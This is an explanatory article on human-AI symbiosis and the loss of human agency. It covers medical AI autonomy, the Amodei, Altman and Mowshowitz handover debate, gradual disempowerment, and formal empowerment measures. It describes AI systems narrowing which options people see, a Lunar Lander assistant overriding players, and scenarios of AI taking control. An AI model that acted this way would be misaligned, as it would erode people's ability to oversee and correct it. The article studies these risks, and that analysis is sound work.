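# Human-AI symbiosis and the replacement of human agency: competing visions and how to test them

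## What augmentation, replacement and symbiosis mean

Human-AI symbiosis is a lasting, close relation between people and artificial intelligence (AI) in which each changes the other. The phrase goes back to a 1960 paper by J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who hoped that people would one day think with a computer much as they think with a colleague. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have since argued over how such a relation would affect the people in it. Some expect AI to extend what people can do and decide, and call this augmentation. Others expect it to take over the work and eventually the decisions, whether because people choose that, competition forces it or nobody notices in time. Both camps use the same few words in different senses, which a small example can show.

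### A doctor and a diagnostic program

A doctor looks at photographs of skin lesions and decides which patients need a biopsy, the removal of a little tissue for testing. Her clinic buys an AI program that reads the same photographs. The program could advise her by showing how likely it is that a lesion is cancer, and she would decide and write the report. It could draft a finished report that takes effect when she signs it. It could decide whether to book the biopsy or send the patient home, and she would have a day to stop it. Or it could decide alone, and she would never see the case.

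American doctors already bill by a scale of this kind. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the country's codes for medical services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts medical software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, and divides autonomous software into three levels. Only one code carried such a label in 2021, but by mid-2026 the association's panel had accepted 43, in fields such as cardiology, cancer care and insulin dosing, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The scale fits the four arrangements fairly well, and its levels differ mainly in what happens when the doctor does nothing.

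| Arrangement | What reaches the patient if the doctor does nothing | Nearest AMA category |
|---|---|---|
| The AI advises | Nothing | Assistive or augmentative |
| The AI drafts, the doctor signs | Nothing | Autonomous, Level I |
| The AI decides, the doctor may object | The AI's decision | Autonomous, Levels II and III |
| The AI decides alone | The AI's decision | None: even Level III requires a clinician to review how the software performs |

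One service can move through several of these arrangements in a short time. In 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI program prescribe acne medication without a doctor's visit. *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions beforehand and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10% a month. So patient 50 gets a draft that a doctor has approved, while patient 5,000 most likely gets a decision that no person has looked at. Both prescriptions carry a clinician's name, so the name is poor evidence of who decided.

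### Three questions inside one word

When the clinic tells its staff that the program will "augment" them, it could mean that the results will be better, that staff will keep their jobs and skills, or that staff will still determine the results.

Whether a person and an AI do better together depends on what they are compared with. In an invented example, a doctor alone judges 85 of 100 lesions correctly, a program alone 92, and the two together 89. The team does better than the doctor alone but worse than the program alone. Researchers speak of synergy only when the team beats the better of the two alone, so this team would have to score above 92. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of sixty years of work on the subject, finds that human-AI teams tend to do worse than the AI alone at judgement tasks, though they do better at creating content.

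The doctor might also keep her job for twenty years but lose the ability to read a photograph unaided, or lose the job while still having that ability. Forecasts about work are often open to both a hopeful and a gloomy reading. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports a forecast by Adam Oskowitz, co-founder of Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions in Utah. He expects AI to take on so many routine tasks that doctors can manage thousands more patients than today. Each remaining doctor would then have a far larger practice, but a given population might need far fewer doctors.

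She determines the result only if it would have been different had she judged differently. Suppose the AI drafts 300 reports a day and she signs every one. Her patients do better than before, because the AI judges 92 cases in 100 correctly and she used to judge 85. Her job is safe for as long as the law requires a doctor's signature, though her skill at judging lesions is probably declining from lack of practice. But she determines nothing, because each patient's report would be the same if a rubber stamp replaced her. The clinic would call this augmentation and could point to its results, and an economist who checked the payroll would find no replacement, but the AI has replaced her in making the decision.

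In the opposite case, a second doctor reads each photograph before she looks at the program's answer, and overrules the program when she disagrees. She keeps her skill and decides every case, but she is right in 89 cases out of 100, and her patients would do slightly better if the program decided alone. People who value the doctor's control will want to keep this arrangement, but people who care only about the patients' results will want to end it. Both groups understand the word "augmentation", but they use it to answer different questions, one about who decides and the other about how well patients do.

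Strict definitions avoid this confusion. Augmentation means that AI raises what a person can do or decide while the person remains a cause of the result. Substitution means that AI does the work or makes the decision, so that the result no longer depends on the person. By these definitions, AI has substituted for the signing doctor even though the doctor still has a job. Whether people keep their jobs and skills is a separate question that has to be examined directly.

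The medical billing codes use the term differently. Under the AMA scale, software is "augmentative" when it turns its input into a new score, index or class that contributes to the patient's care, without offering an interpretation of its own. The label does not depend on whether the doctor's judgement improves or declines as a result. The definition of "assistive" software is the one that mentions better performance by the doctor. The AMA also prefers to read the letters AI as "augmented intelligence", as in its *CPT code set facilitates development of useful AI-powered devices*, so in its vocabulary even fully autonomous software delivers augmented intelligence.

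### Agency, delegation and override

Human agency is a person's ability to form their own aims and to affect what happens by acting on them. One of the doctor's aims is to balance the risk of missing a cancer against the risk of cutting into healthy skin. Whoever picks the probability at which the program recommends a biopsy sets that balance. If the vendor picked it, the doctor can approve or reject recommendations all day while carrying out someone else's view of which mistake is worse. If she picked it herself, after some thought, her aim shapes even the cases she never sees. Counting how many recommendations she approves or rejects is therefore a poor way to measure her agency.

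To delegate is to deliberately hand over a task or decision while remaining able to take it back. A doctor delegates when she chooses the threshold, lets the program sort the easy cases and checks a sample every month. She can no longer take the task back once she has lost the ability to read the photographs, or once the clinic has filled the freed hours with other patients, even if her contract allows it.

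It also matters who delegates the task. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the Doctronic pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, describes the scheme as delegating repetitive tasks to AI. A patient who uses the chatbot instead of visiting a clinic does delegate in the strict sense, since the clinic is still there. The state's doctors as a group did not. Officials waived the law for the company, and five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversee the program. Alan Smith, the head of the state's medical licensing board, told a reporter in an account carried by ABC News that the board learned of the launch from the news. Eleven board members then asked the state to halt the program. The same scheme can thus widen a patient's choices and narrow a profession's, so anyone who calls it augmentation needs to specify whose agency it augments.

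An override occurs when a person rejects or changes what the AI proposed. Overriding takes a doctor little extra effort when the AI only advises, because she has to write a report anyway. When the AI's decision takes effect by default, she has to notice the case, form a view and act in time. Under an earlier version of the billing scale, the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, an override at Level III requires the physician's "initiative to contest" what the software has begun. A low override rate is hard to interpret. A doctor who overrules the program twice in 100 cases may have checked all 100 and agreed with 98, or she may have opened only two.

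Disempowerment is a loss of people's ability to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values and act on that judgement. Writers apply the word to individuals and to humanity as a whole. The doctor could lose any one of these abilities without losing the others. She could stop seeing the situation accurately if the program shows her only the lesions it has flagged, stop judging by her own values if she comes to take the vendor's threshold for granted, or become unable to act on her judgement if the time allowed for objections shrinks to a few seconds.

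### Symbiosis, good and bad

"Symbiotic" is a compliment in everyday speech but a neutral term in biology. The German mycologist Anton de Bary defined symbiosis in the late nineteenth century as the persistent living together of unrelated organisms. *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* recounts how biologists came to classify symbioses by their effect on each partner's genetic fitness, roughly its success in passing on its genes. In mutualism both partners gain, in commensalism one gains and the other is unaffected, and in parasitism one gains at the other's expense. *A Developing Symbiosis* reports that de Bary and Albert Bernhard Frank, who had used the word slightly earlier, meant it to cover all of these. Some later biologists used it only for mutualism, which *Common themes in nutrient acquisition by plant symbiotic microbes* calls a common but incorrect usage. *Structural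 plasticity in root-fungal symbioses* reports that this narrower usage has now almost disappeared from textbooks.

The boundaries between the types are also gradual. The same pair of species can shift from mutualism toward another type as the partners develop or their surroundings change.

Writers on AI usually add a condition that biologists leave out, that each side changes the other; Tong speaks of mutual adaptation. If the doctor's program stays the same for years while she learns its quirks, it is a tool, however much she relies on it. If the vendor instead retrains the program on her corrections, the relation is a symbiosis, and its type depends on how she is affected. It is mutualistic if she learns from the program to spot lesions that she used to miss, and commensal if she ends up neither better nor worse off. It is parasitic for her if the program keeps improving while her own skill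 declines until she cannot work without it, even though her patients may be doing very well.

One weakness of the analogy is that a program has no genes to pass on. The nearest thing to its fitness is perhaps its continued use, and a company profits from that. The biology has still been applied to technology. ANU's *Smartphones*, a 2025 news page of the Australian National University, reports work by the philosopher Brown and the biologist Brooks, who hold that phones and their users are, at least some of the time, like parasites and hosts. Brown draws on evolution to argue that a host needs to be able to detect exploitation and respond to it. She thinks both are hard with a phone because the exploitation is often hidden and people have already handed over tasks such as memory and navigation. The doctor would likewise find it hard to notice that her skill had declined, and then to change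 how she works with the program.

### Licklider and Engelbart

The word "symbiosis" entered computing as a term for a partnership that benefits both sides. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) opens with the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without a certain insect, and the insect, whose larvae feed inside the tree. Licklider distinguished this kind of partnership from ordinary tools, which extend a person's arm or eye while the person supplies all the direction. He also distinguished it from "humanly extended machines", systems that engineers had meant to automate fully and in which people do whatever proved infeasible to automate. A service in which a chatbot handles ordinary requests and passes the awkward ones to a doctor looks rather like a humanly extended machine.

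Licklider's evidence that people needed such a partner was a small study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to log what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He soon found that he was mainly keeping records, so he logged less detail than he had planned. He was startled to find that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case he spent several hours making the results of six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise comparable, because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also admitted that he had chosen problems more by whether the clerical work was feasible than by whether he was intellectually capable of solving them. One man's informal timing of himself is weak evidence for a percentage, and Licklider acknowledged that the sample was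 inadequate. The study is more useful as an account of what he wanted machines to take over.

Licklider wanted computers to take over the preparation. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results "at least in the early years", because he expected machines to eventually outdo the brain at most things. Equal partners do not usually leave all the goals to one side, though Tong reads this as a partnership of equals and Licklider did write of thinking with a computer as with a colleague. He also gave computers a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis, the task that the doctor's program performs. He foresaw the difficulty with the doctor who always signs, writing that when a person and a computer both search for precedents, and the computer suggests what the person was already inclined to do, it becomes hard to separate their contributions.

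The word "augmentation" comes from Engelbart's (1962) *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force's research office. Engelbart defined augmenting a person's intellect as increasing their capability to approach a complex problem, to understand it as their needs require and to derive solutions. His example was an architect working at a screen with a computer "clerk". The architect tries out a building on a hillside and adjusts the walls, while the clerk draws the views and calculates that one window will cause glare on the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes every choice about the building. Engelbart wanted to start with a system for computer programmers, pursue the quickest gains first and use them to achieve the next ones.

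That definition includes comprehension, so a doctor who signs reports she does not understand falls short of it, even if the reports identify lesions correctly. Engelbart was more relaxed about skills. He held that people in a modern culture are already "augmented" by their language, tools, methods and training in all of these, and he credited capability to the whole system of person and means. On that view, a doctor who cannot read a photograph without software has lost no more than a writer who cannot draft a long memo without paper. Others would consider this a serious loss, especially when the software is down or wrong.

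## The competing visions and what each predicts

Licklider and Engelbart both wanted people to set the goals. Their successors disagree about whether people can and should keep that role. Some expect AI to remain a tool that people direct. Others expect it to become part of its user, and some expect people and machines to keep reshaping each other. Still others think the partnership will last only until people hand their decisions to AI, or that people will lose control of those decisions without choosing to. One person can hold different views about different kinds of decisions, which makes public arguments hard to follow.

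### Tools under human direction

Tong presents the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman as Engelbart's most forceful modern successor. Shneiderman wants engineers to build "supertools" instead of artificial teammates, and he argues that more automation need not mean less control. For example, a digital camera automatically measures the light and steadies the image, but the photographer still controls the picture.

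Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, made the best-known argument for this vision in *The Turing Trap*, an essay in the *Daedalus* issue *AI and Society* (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson argued that researchers who try to make machines imitate people end up building substitutes for workers. Workers whom a machine can replace lose bargaining power, in politics as well as over pay, and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. They are then trapped, because they no longer have the power to improve their position. But workers whom a machine helps to do something new are still needed, so they can insist on a share of the gains.

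Brynjolfsson also thought AI that imitates people would bring smaller gains than AI that extends what they can do. In his example, if an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, nobody would have had to work, but there would have been no vaccines. He argued that firms still favor automation partly because American law taxes labor more heavily than capital. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) had already criticized the dominant vision of AI for treating intelligence as autonomous rather than social, and for concentrating power in an engineering elite.

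The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that whether a technology automates or augments work depends on whose work one looks at. They argued that a machine that automates an expert's task can augment many people who lacked that expertise. For example, satellite navigation made London taxi drivers' memory for streets less valuable and let far more people drive for a living.

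In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) try to specify which tools would avoid the trap. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. This is narrower than augmentation because it concerns only what a skill is worth. They distinguish five kinds of technology: those that make workers better at their existing tasks, those that improve existing machines, those that move tasks from workers to machines, those that let less expert people do expert work, and those that create new tasks. They conclude that only the last kind is unambiguously good for workers.

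They illustrate the point with imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. An "Automator" uses cameras on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through a repair, so a certified mechanic's knowledge loses its value. An "Assistant" recommends tests to a trained mechanic and generates practice cases. "Liftoff" extends mechanics' expertise to aerospace work, where there are almost no established technicians to undercut. They also describe a real case from China, where a delivery platform gave couriers with impaired hearing a chatbot that turns their text into speech and customers' speech into text. These couriers had received worse reviews than others with similar experience. After they got the chatbot, the gap closed, and they went on to outperform their hearing colleagues.

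Acemoglu and colleagues expect collaboration to beat automation in many jobs. They argue that a system acting alone must be nearly flawless, whereas an adviser that is sometimes wrong can still help an expert who checks it. But an employer or a patient will compare the machine with the person who would otherwise do the work, who also makes mistakes. The skin-lesion program was far from flawless and still beat the doctor working alone. The software industry may already have passed this point. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, the AI company Anthropic stated in a filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. The figure does not show who chose what to build, which matters most for this vision.

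The same economists acknowledge a second difficulty. They compare an app that coaches custodial workers through their tasks with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, and they guess that the two are technologically similar. The first is designed to support workers' autonomy, while the second is apparently designed to control them, and the economists admit that they cannot forecast which model will win.

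In *wtf is pro worker ai*, Gans finds a paradox in their definition. Expertise commands a high price because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a capability widely will usually lower its value. Universal schooling did this to the skills of the few who could already read, yet nobody calls it anti-worker. This is a good objection to a definition based on the price of skills, but a much weaker one to a definition based on agency, since people who learn to read can do and decide more even if scribes earn less.

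Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, defend human direction on different grounds. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compared AI with electricity and the internet. The 2026 paper charts people by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks, meaning the laws, habits and procedures that slow its adoption. By its account, many AI executives and some of their fiercest critics ignore the bottlenecks, while people who defend existing professions treat them as permanent. Kapoor and colleagues want reformers to work on the bottlenecks, for example by asking whether computer simulation could speed up drug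 testing.

Kapoor and colleagues' argument is more about pace than about who decides. A slow transition gives people time to shape the outcome but does not guarantee that they will still have a say at the end. Some bottlenecks are also places where a person can say no. Kapoor and colleagues criticize resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and advocates of handing decisions to AI use the same example.

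### AI as part of the person

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the head. They imagined two people going to an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so his belief about the address is partly in the notebook. Their principle is that a process that would count as thinking inside the head also counts as thinking outside it. They thought the notebook qualified, though not every handy object would, because Otto always had it with him, could consult it easily, trusted it automatically, and had accepted the information when he wrote it down.

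If the notebook is part of Otto, taking it away is closer to an injury than a theft. By the same reasoning, a person who thinks with an AI every day has gained a faculty, and their doing worse without it proves no more than Inga doing worse without part of her brain would. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that a notebook can affect Otto's thinking, even continually, without being part of it.

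An AI model also fits the conditions less well than a notebook does. Otto wrote every entry himself, whereas a model's answer is usually new to the reader, who therefore cannot have accepted it earlier. The company that runs the model can change it overnight. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether earlier acceptance was essential, but without it, only automatic trust separates a person's own beliefs from beliefs that somebody else has supplied.

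Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, accept much of this danger but still want designers to treat AI as a component of the person. They think safety has to come from the design of the joint system, in which people keep the goals and value judgements, AI does the large-scale pattern-finding, and each constrains the other. In their view, attempts to control the AI from outside will miss how it directs users' attention before they begin to deliberate. The risk they see is unstructured delegation, in which the AI takes over evaluation as well as routine work until independent judgement becomes too hard to recover. They suggest two possible measures of the coupling: mutual information, which here measures how well the person's decisions and the AI's predict each other, and how far the person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions. The doctor who signs every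 report would score very high on mutual information, so that measure cannot distinguish a close partnership from surrender of judgement.

Brain implants are the most literal version of this vision. Their advocates argue that people exchange information with machines only as fast as they can read and type, and that a direct link would let them keep up. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has backed such technology to give people a continued advantage, although he also expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to leave humans "like pet Labradors". The weak step in the argument is the assumption that a faster connection would preserve people's say in decisions, since a link to a machine with better judgement may only deliver the machine's conclusions sooner.

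### Mutual adaptation

Those who take symbiosis literally expect people to shape the goals and ethics of AI agents while the agents change people's decisions and norms. Some roboticists extend this idea to machines that share people's physical space, and proponents of "super co-alignment" extend it to values. The best argument for this view is that people often discover what they want only by working with something that responds, so nobody could write the right instructions in advance. Supporters of this view have to assume that people and AI influence each other roughly equally, which is doubtful when a company adjusts one model for millions of users and each user adapts alone.

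### Partnership as a stage before delegation

Licklider expected the human-computer partnership to be temporary. A study for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He wrote that this left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though the 15 might be 10 or 500. He thought those years should be the most creative in the history of human thought.

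In November 2026 the question of what comes after the partnership became a public dispute. Mills reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She also collected remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he told an interviewer that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research and giving orders to human scientists, and sketched a possible economy in which AI would distribute resources based on what it thought worth rewarding in people. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

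The case for handing control to AI usually starts from self-driving cars. Advocates say that once statistics show the machine crashes less often, a person who insists on driving is putting others at risk, and that the same would hold for curing diseases or preventing disasters. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, answered that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience that a gradual handover was a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

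Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to attribute such a view to him. Defenders of autocracy have always claimed that it decides faster and better than democracy, he wrote, but even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He thought the same argument applied to government by AI. He accused his critics of confusing government by AI with the more ordinary case of an AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He favors much of that kind of automation, but thinks it might be wise to slow it where it destroys jobs too quickly and to limit how freely AI builds its own successors. Axios, which had published Mills's report, stood by it.

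His distinction works well for driving, where nearly everyone agrees on what a good result is and can count the crashes. It works less well when the task includes a choice between goals. A program that allocates hospital beds completes a task, but it also governs the patients, because it determines whose need comes first. The exceptions raise the same problem. The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not specify where the limit on AI building AI should be, while his company, in its filing, described each version of Claude as directly accelerating the next.

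Five days later, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed a different limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to cap how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, since even a well-behaved system might be impossible to control if nobody can understand it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. The cap could rise as confidence in safety measures improves and as people become more capable. It would prolong the stage in which people direct AI, and it would give brain implants a political use, since making people more capable could justify a higher cap. The proposal needs every leading developer to comply, but OpenAI complained that it does not know whether its rivals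 follow comparable standards.

Two critics faulted both sides. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, judged that Amodei's reply matched his earlier public statements but thought that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge. He considers every alternative to a handover that he knows of unstable or worse, except not building superintelligence. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, published in Obsolete, objected that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build machines that replace people. Anthropic once consulted about 1,000 Americans on the principles for its model, but the company decided what to do with the answers.

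The case for handing decisions over to AI depends on people still being able to take them back, even after a long period in which nobody has tried to. A society that stopped making its own decisions about medicine or defense could lose the ability to make them, as a doctor who stops reading photographs can lose that skill.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI is hostile and nobody agrees to a handover. In their account, institutions serve people partly because of votes and consumer choices, and partly because institutions need people. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make and pass on its stories. As AI takes over these functions, institutions need people less and are under less pressure to treat them well. A state that lives on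 oil revenue, and so depends little on its taxpayers, gives some idea of the result.

The effects also reinforce each other. Firms that need few workers gain wealth and use it to buy political influence, and laws and popular culture then shift in ways that make further replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the loss of human agency could become effectively irreversible, and they count this as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

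Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described the economic part in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay published by OpenAI that gives his own views, not the company's. He imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the money better than rival firms whose staff work with AI. If people only slow the business down, its owners and managers have a strong incentive to take their "hands off the wheel". If this happens across the economy, the market may come to serve machines' demands as much as people's. Ball opposes this outcome but believes many in the industry expect it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that they agree on it because it seems inevitable, not because they think it is good.

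People might not notice that they are losing agency. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, has modeled this loss with the mathematician Alvin Moon. In the Homeland Security News Wire interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, he described three ways it could happen. AI can replace people in a decision, join the group that decides, or choose which options people see. He calls the last agenda control and considers it the hardest to detect, because people never learn about the options the AI left out. People might also welcome each step toward losing agency as a relief. He would track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority has become.

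The doubtful premise is that people will not act while they still can. The owners in Ball's example may stop managing their company, but they still own it, and they could spend its profits on human purposes or vote for a government that taxes them. Ball allows that people might benefit tremendously. The bottlenecks Kapoor and colleagues describe would also give voters time to react. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that any firm or country that holds back alone loses ground to competitors, and that a rule requiring human approval may preserve very little human agency, as the example of the doctor who signs every report shows. How strong competition is compared with law and ownership is an empirical question.

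### Predictions

Few of these writers make predictions that a trial could test, so the predictions in the table are inferences from their arguments. Three of the visions imply that people's unaided ability will fall. A withdrawal test, which measures what people can do after they lose access to the AI, could therefore count against the vision of AI as a tool without showing which of the three is right. Override rates are a weaker guide than Boudreaux hopes, since four visions imply a decline. Observing what happens when people do object is more informative.

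Delegation and disempowerment are the hardest to tell apart, because in both the AI eventually does better alone and people do less. They differ in whether people can still set the goals and take a decision back, and in whether people would endorse the change after learning how it came about. However, a person whose values have already shifted may be a poor judge of whether to endorse it.

| Measure | Tools under human direction | AI as part of the person | Mutual adaptation | Partnership before delegation | Gradual disempowerment | Same prediction |
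|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI together, against AI alone | The pair stays ahead | The pair stays ahead if the person keeps judging | The pair's lead grows with time together | AI alone overtakes the pair, task by task | AI alone overtakes the pair | Tools and part of the person; delegation and disempowerment |
| Unaided ability over time | Holds or rises | Falls in whatever the AI takes over | Rises, as people learn from the machine | Falls in delegated tasks | Falls, including the ability to check the AI | Tools and mutual adaptation; the other three |
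| How often overrides change results | Regularly, and for the better | Rarely, because people trust the AI like their own memory | Less often, as each side learns | Rarely, and mostly for the worse | Rarely, even when people object | All except tools expect a decline |
| Whether people on reflection endorse changes in their values | Little change to endorse | Yes, they regard the changes as their own | Yes, and the AI's values change too | Yes, if they chose the handover | No, once they learn what caused the changes | Part of the person and mutual adaptation; delegation on one condition |
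| Human roles over time | New tasks replace old ones | People keep their roles but need AI to fill them | Person and AI share roles, which keep shifting | People set goals and do the work they enjoy | People have few roles and little say over goals | Delegation and disempowerment, on the loss of most work |

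## Formal measures of how much a person still controls

The visions disagree most about whether people will still influence what happens. Several computer scientists have tried to measure that influence. Most build on empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced for animals and robots in *Empowerment* (2005). They had noticed that sugar is useful to a bacterium, rank to a chimpanzee and money to a person largely because each gives its owner more options. Similarly, in the board game Othello, the player with more available moves is better off on average. The researchers wanted a single measure that would cover all these cases without specifying a goal.

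### Empowerment

The measure rests on mutual information, which is how much one can learn about one thing by observing another. Suppose a person sets a light switch to on or off at random while a neighbor watches the window. If the switch works, the neighbor can tell from the light what the person did. The mutual information between action and result is then 1 bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If someone has cut the wire, it is 0 bits, because the light stays the same whatever the person does. A switch that works only some of the time gives a value in between. In symbols, I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A), where H(S) is the uncertainty about the result S before one knows the action A, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

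Mutual information depends on how the person behaves. Someone who never touches a working switch produces 0 bits, although they could turn the light on at any time. Empowerment is therefore defined as the largest mutual information that any pattern of behavior could produce. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) illustrates the difference with an agent that has 100 possible actions, 99 of which lead to the same state. If the agent picks an action at random, the mutual information is less than a tenth of a bit. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because its actions can lead to two different states.

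Empowerment is simple to calculate when every action has a certain result. Knowing the action then removes all uncertainty about the resulting state, so H(S | A) is 0, and H(S) is largest when the person is equally likely to end up in each state they can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derived from this, in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, that empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states.

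If control is measured as the logarithm of the number of states a person can reach, someone who can reach four rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If an assistant unlocks a door to four more rooms, the person has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Suppose the assistant instead guesses which room the person likes best, carries them there and locks the door for good. Even if the guess is right, the person can now reach only one room and has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. They might still rate this assistant higher in a satisfaction survey, because it took them to the room they wanted and saved them the walk.

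Empowerment is narrower than human agency. It measures how much difference a person's actions can make, but not whether their aims are their own, and it counts only differences the person can perceive. A doctor who can change a patient's treatment but never learns how the patient did has no empowerment over the recovery.

### Inferring goals or widening options

Many attempts to build a helpful machine have it work out what the person wants. The formal version is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine pursue the same goal but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to infer the goal from the person's actions while acting on its best guess. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method of training chatbots on people's preferences as a special case of the assistance game, in which the person's actions serve only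 to inform the machine about the goal.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *AvE* that a machine can fail to infer a person's goal, because people do not always act rationally and the true goal may not be among those the machine considers. Even if the machine infers the goal correctly, it must still choose how to help. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could carry the person through or clear a path. Du and colleagues wanted assistants that clear the path, so they added the person's empowerment to the score that the assistant learns to raise.

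The first test used a simulated person standing on a grid with a heavy block on each side. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see where the person wanted to go. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct, always succeeded, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When neither candidate was correct, the person reached the goal in only 55% of trials. Sometimes the assistant pushed a block onto the goal, and the person then stood beside it and gave no further clues. An assistant that raised the person's empowerment succeeded every time, though the person needed 4.8 steps on average. Inferring the goal works better when the list of possible goals is short and correct, and raising empowerment is safer otherwise.

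Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A program shared the controls and could overrule the player. Players succeeded 17% of the time with a program that had learned only to land, and 33% of the time with one that also earned a small bonus for keeping the craft controllable. The bonus was a rough substitute for empowerment, which takes too long to calculate exactly during a game. When the bonus was too large, the program tended to override the player and hover.

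Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, switched to a quantity that is easier to estimate. Their "effective empowerment" is the mutual information given how the person actually behaves, rather than the largest value that any behavior could produce. They tested an assistant based on it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a program that imitates human players in place of a real person. In a cramped kitchen the pair scored 91 points, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred the goal and 69 for one that moved at random. The new assistant also did best in two other kitchens.

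The doctor who signs every report has 1 bit of empowerment over each case, because the report would not go out if she refused to sign. Her effective empowerment is 0, because she always signs. Effective empowerment is therefore the better guide to whether AI has replaced her in the decision, but it does not distinguish a person who has stopped choosing from one with firm preferences. It is also 0 for a person who can reach eight rooms and always goes to the library because they love reading.

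Myers and colleagues also proved that the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the average reward people obtain, so increasing effective empowerment raises the lower limit on that average. The proof assumes that people are equally likely to have any possible aim, pursue their aims fairly rationally and could eventually reach any state. Real people are more likely to have some aims than others, and a lower limit on the average across all possible aims guarantees little to any one person.

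Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to a language model that helps people write computer code. If a programmer's next words are easy to predict, they reveal little about where the program is going, so typing them gives the programmer little effective empowerment. The researchers trained the assistant to complete the predictable text and stop where the continuation became uncertain, reasoning that the programmer has a decision to make there. Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which, and 78% said they preferred the one that stopped early. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% for the ordinary assistant, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted. The assistant that stopped early also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long.

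In a larger test on 554 programming problems, another language model acting as the programmer solved nearly three times as many with the new assistant as with a baseline. But neither test measured how much influence the programmer had over the finished program. Predictability is also an imperfect sign that a step is unimportant. A doctor's decision not to operate on a frail patient may be entirely predictable and still be the most important thing she does that day.

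Researchers can also score an assistant's behavior directly, as *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) does for chatbots. In one group of tests, a simulated student asks for guidance on a question but not for the answer. The chatbot scores well if it supplies the background and leaves the answer to the student, because learning makes people better able to shape their future.

### How serving people's intentions could use up their agency

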